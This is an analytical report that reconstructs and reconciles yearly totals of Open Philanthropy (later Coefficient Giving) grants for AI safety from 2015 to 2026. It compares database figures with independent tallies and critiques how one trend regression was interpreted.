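An average of about $31 million a year over seven years totals roughly $216 million. Over $110 million of that went out before the spring of 2019, which leaves about $105 million for the rest of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Five grants in 2021 account for $70 million of the remainder. Even if the other $35 million or so had all gone out in 2020, that year's total would have been well below those of 2019 and 2021.

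The slope of the line and the scatter of the totals around it narrow the range further. Grilo's correlation between year and total was 0.65. This is low for a steadily rising series but consistent with one that alternates between high and low years. In the combinations of yearly totals that match all these figures, 2019 is roughly $60 million to $75 million, 2020 is $10 million to $20 million, and 2021 is $75 million to $80 million.

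The grants on record for 2020 are consistent with a year of relatively little grantmaking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $7.7 million, and $2.3 million went to that year's AI Fellowship. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford, received $450,000 to support visiting researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. In October, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received two grants totaling $141,094. In January, the public relations firm Press Shop received $17,000 for work on *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about AI risk (Good Ventures' *Grants Database*).

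The yearly totals add up to about the running total on Open Philanthropy's own website. In about the spring of 2024, its page for the AI programme listed more than 240 grants, worth more than $370 million. The $216 million up to 2021, the sums for 2022 and 2023, and $10.9 million from the first months of 2024 come to $371 million.

The grant counts match less closely. Grilo's 107 grants and the entries after July 2022 total 205, at least 35 fewer than the website's count. Since the dollar totals nearly match, the missing grants must be small. If the website rounded down to the nearest $10 million, they are unlikely to total much more than $10 million.

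### How few grants make each peak

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit research lab. That grant makes up 83% of the total up to July. The other four grants came to just under $6 million and went to AI researchers in Montreal, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, UCLA's law school, and the online machine learning journal *Distill*.

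The 2019 peak is even more clearly due to a single grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the award to January 2019 and lists the full $55 million under AI. The money was to launch a think tank under Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services, and to last five years, which comes to $11 million a year if spread evenly. Other 2019 grants were far smaller. The AI Fellowship received $2.3 million, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1.1 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, to fund students.

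Five grants made up about nine-tenths of the 2021 total:

| Recipient | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $39m | The Georgetown think tank |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | About $11m | A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Redwood Research | $9.4m | A nonprofit doing technical AI safety research |
| CSET | $8m | The same think tank, for general support |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $2.5m | A research group on AI policy |

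CSET appears twice in that table although its first grant still had more than two years to run. Open Philanthropy said the $8 million was meant to add to the original support, "particularly for its work on the intersection of security and artificial intelligence". So the jump in 2021 reflected extra money for an organisation it was already supporting, not simply a renewal. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $102 million to CSET, nearly half of all its AI commitments since 2015. CSET and OpenAI together had received about 60%.

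This makes the yearly totals a poor measure of how fast the rest of the AI programme was growing. The totals are steadier without each year's largest recipient: $1 million in 2016, between $6 million and $16 million in 2017, at most about $20 million in 2019, around $30 million in 2021, and about $60 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy therefore supported a much wider range of people and projects in 2022 than in 2021, although the full total hardly changed.

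In 2017 or 2019, one grant decision could double the year's total. After 2021, no single grant dominates a year. The largest grant was 19% of the total in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when it took seven grants to reach 60%. The later totals are therefore better evidence of how much Open Philanthropy meant to spend on AI.

Personal trust still mattered for the larger sums. RAND, an American policy research institute, received two AI grants totaling $16 million in 2023. Matheny, the founding head of CSET, was its president by then. Open Philanthropy described a later $6 million gift to RAND as "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny.

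The label also affects the size of the peaks. The AI total includes all of CSET's 2019 grant, although CSET studies emerging technologies and national security in general. Counting only CSET's work on AI would give a smaller peak, but there is no obvious way to decide how much smaller.

### 2022 in full

In the filtered copy of the database, 47 grants from 2022 carry the AI label and total $72.3 million. Another 44 carry the label "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", the older name for capacity building, and total $72.5 million. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters a great deal morally, which leads many supporters to work on preventing human extinction.

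Counting both labels therefore doubles the year, from about $72 million to about $145 million.

| | AI | Longtermist community growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the filtered copy | $72.3m* (47 grants) | $72.5m* (44 grants) |
| Sum after corrections | $74.6m* (52 grants) | $72.2m* (43 grants) |
| Largest grants | Alignment projects, $14.5m; Massachusetts Institute of Technology, $13.3m; Redwood Research, $10.7m; Center for AI Safety, $5.2m | Effective Ventures Foundation, $11.4m; shared offices in Harvard Square, $8.9m; Effective Altruism Funds, $7.8m; Atlas Fellowship, $5.0m |

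The corrections come from comparing the June to December entries with Good Ventures' more recent list. Most amounts match to the dollar, but a few are higher on the newer list. A grant to the Center for a New American Security rose from $4.8 million to $5.1 million, and one for a small dataset project rose from $30,000 to $40,000. Under the community growth label, an entry for translation projects rose from $0.6 million to $1.3 million. Good Ventures also lists four AI grants, totaling $310,700, that are missing from the filtered copy. The largest is $200,000 to Arizona State University for research on adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool).

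The last correction moves the Century Fellowship's 2022 cohort from community growth to AI. The filtered copy labels it community growth, at $1.0 million, but Good Ventures' list labels it both AI and longtermism, at $1.6 million, and the rule used here counts it as AI. This move accounts for most of the difference between $72.3 million and $74.6 million. The community growth total loses $1.0 million but gains $0.7 million from the translation projects, so it hardly changes.

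Another easy mistake when adding up the second column of the filtered copy is to include eight community growth grants from 2016 to 2019, which are listed among those from 2022. They are worth $10.7 million and would raise the sum to $83.2 million.

Neither $75 million nor $145 million accurately measures what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety in 2022, because the community growth grants vary in how closely they relate to it. Some are very close. BlueDot Impact, which received $2.0 million, runs courses on AI safety, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $4.5 million, runs LessWrong, the site where Cotra posted her biological anchors report. Others have much less to do with AI, such as $4.7 million for a European summer programme on rationality and $1.3 million for translating texts on effective altruism. The largest community growth grant was general support for the Effective Ventures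 Foundation, whose projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It is hard to say what share of that money concerned AI.

The narrow total is easier to reproduce because anyone can apply the label, but it leaves out much of what the funder did to increase the number of people working on AI safety. The wide total includes that work, along with many other things. Either total can be used to compare years, as long as it is the same one throughout. Comparing the narrow total for 2021 with the wide total for 2022 would make the budget appear to have nearly doubled, although spending under the AI label barely changed.

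Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI commitments were spread across the year, with $39.0 million from January to May and $35.6 million from June to December. Most of the January to May total came from two awards, $13.3 million in March to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and their effects, and $14.5 million in April for a set of alignment projects. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

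### 2023 and 2024

The $69.1 million for 2023 is probably a little low, because it comes from Good Ventures' list, which leaves out some grants to individuals, companies and small organisations. For June to December 2022, the filtered copy has nine such AI grants, worth $1.4 million, or 4% of the AI total for those months. They include $457,380 to the company Conjecture to run a research mentorship in London, and $110,000 each to an independent researcher and a journalist. If the same share is missing from 2023, that year's total was nearer $72 million. With either total, spending in 2023 was slightly below that of 2022 or about level with it.

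April 2023 was by far the busiest month of the year, with 11 AI grants worth $26.1 million. Epoch received $6.9 million, and the US National Science Foundation received $5.0 million for a research programme on safe machine learning systems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $4.0 million. The forecasting site Metaculus received $3.0 million through a grant that also has a biosecurity label. Counting only half of that grant would lower the year's total by $1.5 million. The five 2023 grants with more than one label total $3.7 million, so counting them in full makes little difference.

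The total for 2024 is the least certain of the recent ones. Good Ventures' list has $10.9 million in AI grants up to April. The website's running count then rose by about $80 million, from over $370 million to over $450 million (more than 320 grants) by May 2025. Around $27 million of that increase belongs to early 2025, according to the funder's list of AI grants from that time. Subtracting the $27 million from the increase and adding the $10.9 million gives about $64 million for 2024. The running count was rounded and some grants appear late, so the true figure could be $10 million or more higher or lower.

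### Entries that change after the fact

The total for a given year may change when it is recalculated years later, partly because some grants are added to the database late. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* mentions an earlier grant to the same recipient in July 2017, but that grant is missing from riceissa's August 2017 copy of the database. The most recent year's total is therefore usually too low, which can make steady giving look like a decline.

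Grant amounts also change. The dataset project that grew to $40,000 is a grant from June 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* records that Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024. The extra $10,000 now counts towards 2022, although Open Philanthropy decided on it nearly two years later. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy similarly updated a 2022 entry for individuals' work and study. These sums are small, but they all add later funding to an earlier year's total, which matters when judging whether spending rose before or after some event.

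Larger revisions occur under other labels. A grant to Training for Good, which places people in AI policy and journalism, is listed as $575,000 in Good Ventures' April 2024 list and $999,000 in a later version of Open Philanthropy's database. A grant to the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian charity, fell from $1,278,332 to $1,071,597 between two versions of Good Ventures' list.

The database does not always give similar grants the same label. MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety work by pairing new researchers with experienced mentors, received $1.6 million through two organisations in June 2023, and both grants had the AI label. In November it received another $3.4 million through the same two organisations, but those grants had the label "Global Catastrophic Risks". If they had also had the AI label, the AI total for 2023 would be $72.4 million.

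Open Philanthropy also renamed whole categories. In 2022, a $2.3 million grant to the video producer Should We Studio fell under longtermist community growth. A later version of its database lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search for the old category name would no longer find it. In Good Ventures' list, many grants once labeled "Effective Altruism" are now labeled "Effective Giving and Careers".

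The website and its downloadable file did not always match either. When Grilo downloaded the file in 2022, only three grants in it had the AI label, compared with 107 on the website. He trusted the website, which was clearly right, since three grants could not account for a programme of that size. Anyone relying on the file alone would have missed almost all of Open Philanthropy's AI giving.

Newer AI grants can also lack the AI label. In June 2025, Good Ventures listed $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, an organisation best known for AI safety courses, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". That is more than double the largest AI-labelled grant of 2023. As capacity building grants grow, the AI label covers a smaller share of the funder's AI spending.

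### What never appears

Some grants never appear in the database. Open Philanthropy withholds some for safety, impact or privacy reasons, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*. It also pays some people as contractors instead of giving them grants, and says it typically does not publish pages for those agreements.

Comparing two counts gives a rough sense of the gap. Open Philanthropy had recommended more than 3,500 grants by early 2025, while Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the database, lists about 2,600. The difference is about a quarter of all grants, but it overstates what is missing because one entry can cover several grants. For example, one AI entry combines two grants to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, and another covers the $14.5 million given to many recipients for alignment projects in 2022. The missing grants may also be spread unevenly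 across causes. The running count for AI on Open Philanthropy's website suggests that the series above lacks a fair number of grants but little money. However, that count may also leave out the unpublished grants, in which case it can't show how much is missing.

Open Philanthropy's list from early 2025 has no amount for at least one AI grant, which went to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and the theory of computation. Any total therefore counts that grant as zero.

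The totals also exclude money from other donors, which matters mainly for 2024, when it made up about 15% of funds across all causes. Its share of AI funding may have been higher or lower, so the AI total can't be reliably scaled up to include it.

Award dates also differ from payment dates. Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for AI Safety $5,160,000 in November 2022 and $4,025,729 in April 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, shows Good Ventures paying the centre $9,185,729 in 2023, the sum of the two awards. A total based on tax filings would put all of it in 2023, while the committed total puts more than half in 2022.

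## Independent tallies and why they disagree

Several people outside Open Philanthropy have added up its AI grants, and most of their figures are lower than the totals from the grants database. Many of the gaps have simple causes, such as leaving out policy grants or averaging over several years. The 2023 gap is harder to explain. It also matters most for the question of timing, because one outside figure makes it look as if Open Philanthropy cut its AI giving by more than a third in the year of Davidson's takeoff report.

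Grilo's July 2022 count covers every grant with the AI label. Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024) uses the same label but includes only technical work. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (July 2023, last revised January 2025) surveys all the major funders. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) and Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) cover funding across the whole effective altruism movement.

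McAleese also lists two older estimates of total AI safety spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated about $9 million for 2017, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020.

| Period | Grants database, AI label | Outside figure | What the outside figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $36.0m by July, at most about $46m | $9m (Centre for Effective Altruism) | Budgets across the field |
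| 2019 | $60m to $75m | $40m (80,000 Hours) | Three-year average, plus a guess for other donors |
| 2020 | $10m to $20m | $10m to $50m (Ord) | Spending from all sources |
| 2022 | $74.6m | $62.1m (Barnes) | No policy grants, no evaluations |
| 2023 | $69.1m | $43.4m (Barnes) | No policy grants, no evaluations |
| 2023 | $69.1m | $46m (McAleese) | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | About $65m | $28m by October (Barnes) | No policy grants |
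| 2015 to 2023 | About $360m | $336m (McAleese) | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |

Grilo's count has no row in the table because the database totals for 2019 to 2021 are partly based on his trend line, so his count isn't an independent check on them.

### Budgets and averages

The gap is proportionally largest for 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate for the whole field is a quarter of what Open Philanthropy alone committed by July of that year. The Centre added up the yearly budgets of research organisations, so a three-year grant would count only as the recipient spent it. That doesn't account for the whole difference. One year's share of the three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI is $10 million, more than the Centre's entire estimate, so the Centre can't have included a full year of it.

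80,000 Hours based its $40 million figure for 2019 on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019, because the grants were "lumpy" and often covered three years or more. It then made small adjustments and added part of the $30 million a year that it guessed other donors gave to long-term causes and to the movement itself. The database totals for those three years add up to between about $107 million and $122 million, or $36 million to $41 million a year, so the average alone accounts for at least nine-tenths of the $40 million. The figure still looks like spending for a single year, and McAleese repeats it as the amount that effective altruists spent on AI safety in 2019.

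So the two sources differ only in how they spread the grants over time. The average can't show when an increase happened, because it smooths out the jump in January 2019.

The same article has some evidence about what people in effective altruism wanted before the long forecasts came out. By its rough estimate, AI had 13% of the movement's people and money in 2019. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought the right share was 28%, and a 2019 survey of a similar group found much the same. So leading figures in the movement already wanted much more AI work a year before Roodman's growth model appeared. 80,000 Hours cautioned that many of the 2020 attendees worked for organisations focused on the long-term future, which may have influenced their answers.

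### Technical work without policy

Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's grant list, kept the entries labeled AI and sorted them into policy and everything else, mostly by reading the grants' names. Barnes calls the second group technical AI safety, but it includes forecasting and field building as well as laboratory research.

The 2022 figure is a good test of this method because the full list of grants is available. Eight of that year's AI grants are clearly policy work from their names, including $5.1 million to the Center for a New American Security and $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities for AI governance. The eight total about $11.4 million. Subtracting them from $74.6 million leaves $63.2 million, only about $1 million more than Barnes's figure, which also excludes evaluations. The two figures are this close only if the technical category is broad enough to include the $13.3 million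 given to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends.

Barnes's main finding was that Open Philanthropy's technical funding, excluding evaluations of what AI systems can do, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. By the time of the count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals. Barnes worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

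Recorded spending did fall, but by less than it sounds. The grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the $14.5 million for alignment projects together make up 45% of the 2022 figure and exceed the whole decline from 2022 to 2023. Leaving out evaluations also removes most of the 2024 money. With evaluations included, spending was $28 million in about ten months, or roughly $34 million a year, which is around 45% below the 2022 figure.

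The projection for 2024 is even less reliable. If 68% of $28 million went to evaluations, about $9 million went to everything else, and scaling that from ten months to twelve gives the $10.8 million. This assumes the list was complete in October, but Open Philanthropy often posted grants months after making them. Barnes's count is better evidence of a shift towards evaluations than of the amount spent on technical work in 2024.

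### The missing $23 million in 2023

McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023 at about $46 million, $23 million less than the total from Good Ventures' list. In a later copy of the database, the ten largest AI grants of that year add up to about $52 million by themselves. Either McAleese used a narrower definition of AI safety, or some of the grants were added to the database after his count.

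The narrower definition has some merit. McAleese set out to measure research on reducing risks from advanced AI, which might exclude policy grants. Two of the four largest grants in 2023 went to RAND, and at least one of them is only loosely connected to AI safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Jason Matheny divided $10.5 million among several projects, including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. None of McAleese's five example grants for 2023 is for policy. His $46 million is also close to the $43.4 million that Barnes found after removing policy and evaluations.

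McAleese's running total is strong evidence against this explanation. He estimated that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled about $336 million, or $290 million through 2022 after subtracting his $46 million for 2023. The database lists $291 million in AI grants for the same years, including policy grants. CSET, a policy think tank, received $102 million of that, so a total without policy grants would be below $190 million. For a narrower definition to explain the $46 million, McAleese would have had to include policy grants in every year except 2023, and his description of his method doesn't suggest that he did.

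McAleese did deliberately subtract Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, so that the same dollars would not appear twice in his chart. The fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and gets about half of its money from Open Philanthropy. It received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, so the subtraction explains at most about an eighth of the gap.

Late entries fit the figures much better. McAleese's account of Open Philanthropy stops at 2023, and he describes the Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 spending as a plan. So he probably did this count around the beginning of 2024 and left it unchanged when he added the 2024 data a year later.

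As a rough check, the running count on Open Philanthropy's website in the spring of 2024, minus the grants from early 2024, comes to around 230 grants worth $359 million. McAleese's total and his average of $1.67 million per grant imply that his copy had about 200 grants. It was short by roughly 30 grants and $23 million, and the gap for 2023 is also $23 million. The exact match is partly luck because the website's figures are rounded, but the missing amount is clearly close to the 2023 gap.

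The most likely large omission is the $10.5 million grant to RAND, because Open Philanthropy awarded it in October 2023. Leaving it out would only lower the 2023 total to $58.6 million, so grants worth about another $12 million must also have been missing. Grants didn't appear strictly in order of award, since McAleese's examples include $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, from November. Identifying the missing grants would require the exact list he used.

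McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023 implies that AI grants fell by 38% from 2022. With the later entries included, they fell by about 7%. His tally for 2024 is $63.6 million, which is in line with the database estimate. Compared with his 2023 figure, that is a rise of 38% in the year after the takeoff report, but the more complete totals show no rise in 2024.

### Labels, duplicates and inflation

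Maule's spreadsheet combines the public grant records of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and other funders in effective altruism. By 2022 it covered $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which 63% went to global health. He sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into broader causes and grouped AI with biosecurity and other long-term risks, so his published totals include no separate figure for AI.

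Open Philanthropy had committed $39.0 million to AI in 2022 by the end of May, but one reader counted only $1.8 million for the year so far, all of it through the AI Fellowship. From this, the reader concluded that the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given more than ten times as much as Open Philanthropy.

Maule traced the error to the way Open Philanthropy nested its labels. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" sat inside a wider label, "Longtermism", and the downloadable file kept only one label for each grant. A March 2022 grant of over $13 million carried both labels on the website but only "Longtermism" in the file. The same fault probably explains why Grilo found just three AI grants in the file he downloaded in July 2022. Open Philanthropy had apparently fixed the problem by 2024, since Barnes also worked from a download and got a 2022 figure that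 matches the full list.

Late entries also affected Maule's work. When he compiled the data, Open Philanthropy had posted its 2022 grants only up to about June. In earlier years, 49% of its giving had come in the first half, so he divided the 2022 figure by 0.49 to estimate the full year. This method is reasonable for a large funder's total across all causes, but it would be badly wrong for a programme with a few huge grants. For AI in 2019, it would have turned the $55 million that CSET received in January into an estimate of $112 million, far more than the year's actual total.

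Tallies of several funders also have to avoid double-counting money that one funder gives through another. Maule excluded the money Open Philanthropy gave through GiveWell from GiveWell's total. A November 2025 update of the same spreadsheet subtracted it from Open Philanthropy's total instead. The choice changes both funders' totals but not the figures for AI, which GiveWell does not fund.

The update also converted everything to 2025 dollars. This raises the earlier years relative to the later ones, so growth looks slower, but the effect on AI grants is small. At the 1.75% a year that Grilo used, converting 2015 dollars to 2020 dollars adds about 9%, while the database total can triple or fall by two-thirds from one year to the next. One of Maule's readers suggested adjusting for the wages of knowledge workers instead of consumer prices, which would be closer to what most AI grants buy.

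At first the update seemed to show that giving by effective altruist funders had declined steadily since 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders, along with Open Philanthropy grants that were unpublished or not yet posted. The additions made the recent years more complete, but nobody had made the same correction for earlier years, so the two periods were no longer comparable. Any series that corrects only its latest years will tend to show a rise where the correction begins.

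### A trend line through seven points

Grilo used his straight line through the totals for 2015 to 2021 to test whether they followed a trend. His results, in 2020 dollars, were:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope | $9.34m a year |
| Standard error of the slope | $4.88m a year |
| R² | 0.42 |
| p-value | 0.11 |

The slope is the average yearly increase along the line. The R² value means that the line accounts for 42% of the variation between years, leaving more than half as scatter. The standard error measures how uncertain the slope is. With only seven points, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either way:

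9.34 ± 2.57 × 4.88 ≈ −3.2 to 21.9

The totals are therefore compatible with growth of $22 million a year, and also with a slight decline.

The p-value of about 0.11 means that if the totals varied at random around a constant level, about 11% of seven-year periods would show a slope at least as steep as Grilo's, either up or down. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so chance can't be ruled out.

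Grilo subtracted the p-value from 1 and reported, after rounding, a "confidence of 90%" that the yearly amount had grown. This is a common mistake. The p-value is how likely such data would be if there were no trend. It does not give the probability that a trend exists, which also depends on how plausible a trend was beforehand. Growth was plausible from the start because the programme began with a single grant in 2015.

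Grilo's other regression makes the error easier to see. He tested whether individual grants had become smaller over time, got a p-value of 0.54 and reported 50% confidence that they had. If the fitted line had been almost flat, the p-value would have been close to 1, and by the same reasoning his confidence would have been close to zero. But a flat line is equally good evidence for a small rise and a small fall, so each should get about 50%.

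Calculating the probability that the trend was upward requires an assumption about which slopes were likely before seeing the data. If every slope was equally likely and the scatter follows a normal distribution, the probability is 1 − p/2, or about 94%. That is higher than Grilo's figure, so his mistake did not exaggerate the case for growth.

Yearly spending rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to at least $75 million in 2021. These figures are the funder's actual commitments, not a sample, so no statistical inference is needed to show the increase. The regression bears on the harder question of whether spending grew steadily despite the swings or a few large grants happened to fall late in the period.

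A straight-line regression is poorly suited to that question because it assumes that each year's deviation from the line is independent of the previous year's. Multi-year grants break this assumption. A funder that has just promised a recipient five years of money has less reason to give it another large grant the next year, so a high yearly total tends to be followed by a low one.

Grilo found that grant sizes are not normally distributed, but that their logarithms might be. In such a distribution, most grants are modest and a few very large ones account for much of the money. McAleese's figures show the same pattern, with a median grant of about $257,000 and an average more than six times as large. A single decision about a large grant can therefore change the slope. Without 2021, the slope of the database totals is only about $6 million a year.

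The seven points also can't show whether growth sped up after the forecasts. Only one of them, 2021, comes after the year Cotra posted her biological anchors report, and CSET alone received $47 million of that year's total.

Grilo's line predicts $105 million in AI grants for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus at the time expected $70.4 million and $125 million. The scatter around Grilo's line implies a 95% range for 2025 from below zero to about $228 million, so a large miss would not have been surprising. The actual figure was about $400 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counts somewhat more than the old AI label did. Spending had left the earlier trend, since the scatter seen up to 2021 can't easily account for an error that large.

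## The funder's own totals for 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 total at $351 million, which is below the bulletin's $400 million but more than three times the prediction from Grilo's line. It published this figure in September 2026, along with a 2024 total and a 2026 forecast. All three cover money committed to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding".

| Period | Committed | Change from the year before |
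|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | – |
| 2025 | $351m | +109% |
| 2026 (forecast) | Over $1bn | At least +185% |
| August 2026 alone | $352m | – |

The forecast total of $1 billion for 2026 would be about six times the 2024 total. The forecast dates from about 9 September, judging by the page for Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives that began the same day. Nearly four months of the year remained, so the final total could still differ. An increase over 2025 was already certain, because the commitments made in August alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025. If the 2026 total reaches $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million each, twice the 2025 monthly average of $29 million.

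In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. But by May, when it was recruiting grantmakers, it expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone.

No newer AI total had appeared by early December. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced more money for global health in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* but gave no figure for AI. The announcement does show that grants can total much less than the amount committed, since Coefficient Giving had set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and had funded $373.4 million of grants by the end of November. If "committed" is used as loosely for AI, a later count of individual grants could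 be well below $1 billion.

Biosecurity grants also rose, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, slightly faster than AI grants in percentage terms, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. Giving across all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the 2024 total at about $650 million, which would mean that AI's share rose from about a quarter to about a third, and that AI accounted for roughly half of the increase in 2025.

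### The largest grants of 2026

The three largest AI grants that Coefficient Giving named in September add up to about $298 million, or 30% of a $1 billion year.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of $1bn | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | 16% | Length not published |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m | 7% | About $35m, over two years |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 7% | About $23m, over three years |

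Resolution is a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grant is the funder's largest ever for AI safety. It is nearly three times what CSET received in 2019 and about twice the highest yearly total for AI-labelled grants up to 2024.

Even so, these grants make up a much smaller share of the 2026 total than the OpenAI and CSET grants did of the early peaks. Without the three, the 2026 total would be about $700 million, twice the 2025 total. Resolution's 16% share is close to the largest grant's share in 2022 and 2023, although those shares are of a narrower total.

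Coefficient Giving says that it made most of its grants over $20 million to date for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, in 2026. It had made at least four before then: one to OpenAI, two to CSET and one to BlueDot Impact. So it must have made at least five in 2026, and the table includes only three of them.

Sources give different amounts for Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gave $36 million on 4 September. A few days later, Coefficient Giving gave more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may be one year's share of the larger, since half of $70 million is $35 million, or it may be an earlier grant. Adding the two could count the same money twice.

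Much of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in later years. The Redwood and Epoch grants add $138 million to the committed total, but spread evenly over their terms they come to about $58 million a year. An annualised series would therefore rise more slowly in 2026 and keep rising in 2027, even if new commitments stayed level.

Epoch's renewal also provides a measure of growth that doesn't depend on the definition of AI safety. The $68 million is more than double what the funder gave Epoch over the previous four years, so the earlier support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The new yearly rate is at least 2.7 times the earlier average.

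### Reconciling the figures for 2024

At least five different totals are in circulation for 2024, and the largest is six times the smallest.

| Total | Who gave it, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28m | Barnes, October 2024 | AI-labelled grants posted by then, without policy |
| $46m | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical AI safety |
| About $50m | Open Philanthropy, March 2025 | Technical AI safety research projects |
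| About $64m | McAleese, January 2025 | Published AI safety grants |
| $168m | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The $28 million is low mainly because Barnes counted in October, before some approved grants had reached the database. At the pace of the first ten months, November and December would have added about $6 million. The other $12 million to $16 million must have come from grants that were late to appear in the database or from unusually high spending at the end of the year.

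The "roughly $50 million" is probably the $46 million total rounded up. McAleese's count is also $46 million, but it is for 2023 and covers a wider set of grants.

The often-repeated figure of 68% for evaluations and benchmarks in 2024 is a share of the $28 million on Barnes's incomplete list, or about $19 million. Longterm Wiki's summary applies it to the roughly $50 million it says the funder spent on AI safety that year. Open Philanthropy reported spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, which is about half of the full technical total. Other kinds of evaluation would raise the share, but the funder's figures don't support applying 68% to the whole $50 million.

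The $64 million figure is McAleese's rounded tally and has no official source. It matches the estimate from the website's running count, but both rely on published grants, so they could share the same omissions. It is still useful as the closest figure to a 2024 entry in the database series. It exceeds the technical total by $14 million to $18 million, which is a plausible amount for governance and policy, since grants with plainly policy-related names came to $11.4 million in 2022.

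The $168 million is higher still, by more than $100 million. Subtracting the $46 million for technical work leaves $122 million, most of which was probably for fieldbuilding, which the funder's older documents call capacity building. Security is unlikely to account for much of it. Open Philanthropy admitted in March 2025 that nobody on its staff had clearly been in charge of information security for AI, which includes preventing the theft of AI models, although it had made a number of grants. McAleese's tally and the running count would both have missed most of the fieldbuilding because it wasn't labeled as AI.

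### Whether the $168 million includes governance

Coefficient Giving did not say whether its $168 million includes governance grants. The phrase "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", read literally, excludes them. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 also described governance and policy as the work of a separate team, with its own call for proposals.

On the other hand, $122 million is a lot for security and fieldbuilding alone. It is about 70% more than all the longtermist community growth grants of 2022, many of which had little to do with AI. The gap would be easier to explain if the total included governance, unpublished grants, or money from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also cited Epoch's renewal as an example of the growth of its AI work, and Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handles governance, was one of the two people who recommended the renewal. If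 the total excludes Epoch, the largest grants' share of the 2026 total drops from 30% to about 23%.

The literal reading is somewhat more likely. For 2024 the choice matters little, because governance grants of $14 million to $18 million are only about a tenth of $168 million. It could matter more in 2026 if governance funding has grown as quickly as technical funding.

### Two totals for 2025

The bulletin's $400 million for 2025 is 14% more than the funder's $351 million. The bulletin's figure covers two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. According to Longterm Wiki, the first supports technical research, governance, capacity building and projects that would matter most if transformative AI came soon, and the second supports work that cuts across several risks. The bulletin's total therefore includes governance grants, and probably some grants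 that have little to do with AI.

A count of public grants should otherwise be too low, because it misses unpublished ones. The bulletin found 226 grants in the two funds, while Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 from its technical AI safety team alone, worth $157 million. If all of those were public, at most about 25 grants would have to make up the other $243 million, averaging nearly $10 million each. More likely, many small technical grants are missing from the public lists or share an entry with others.

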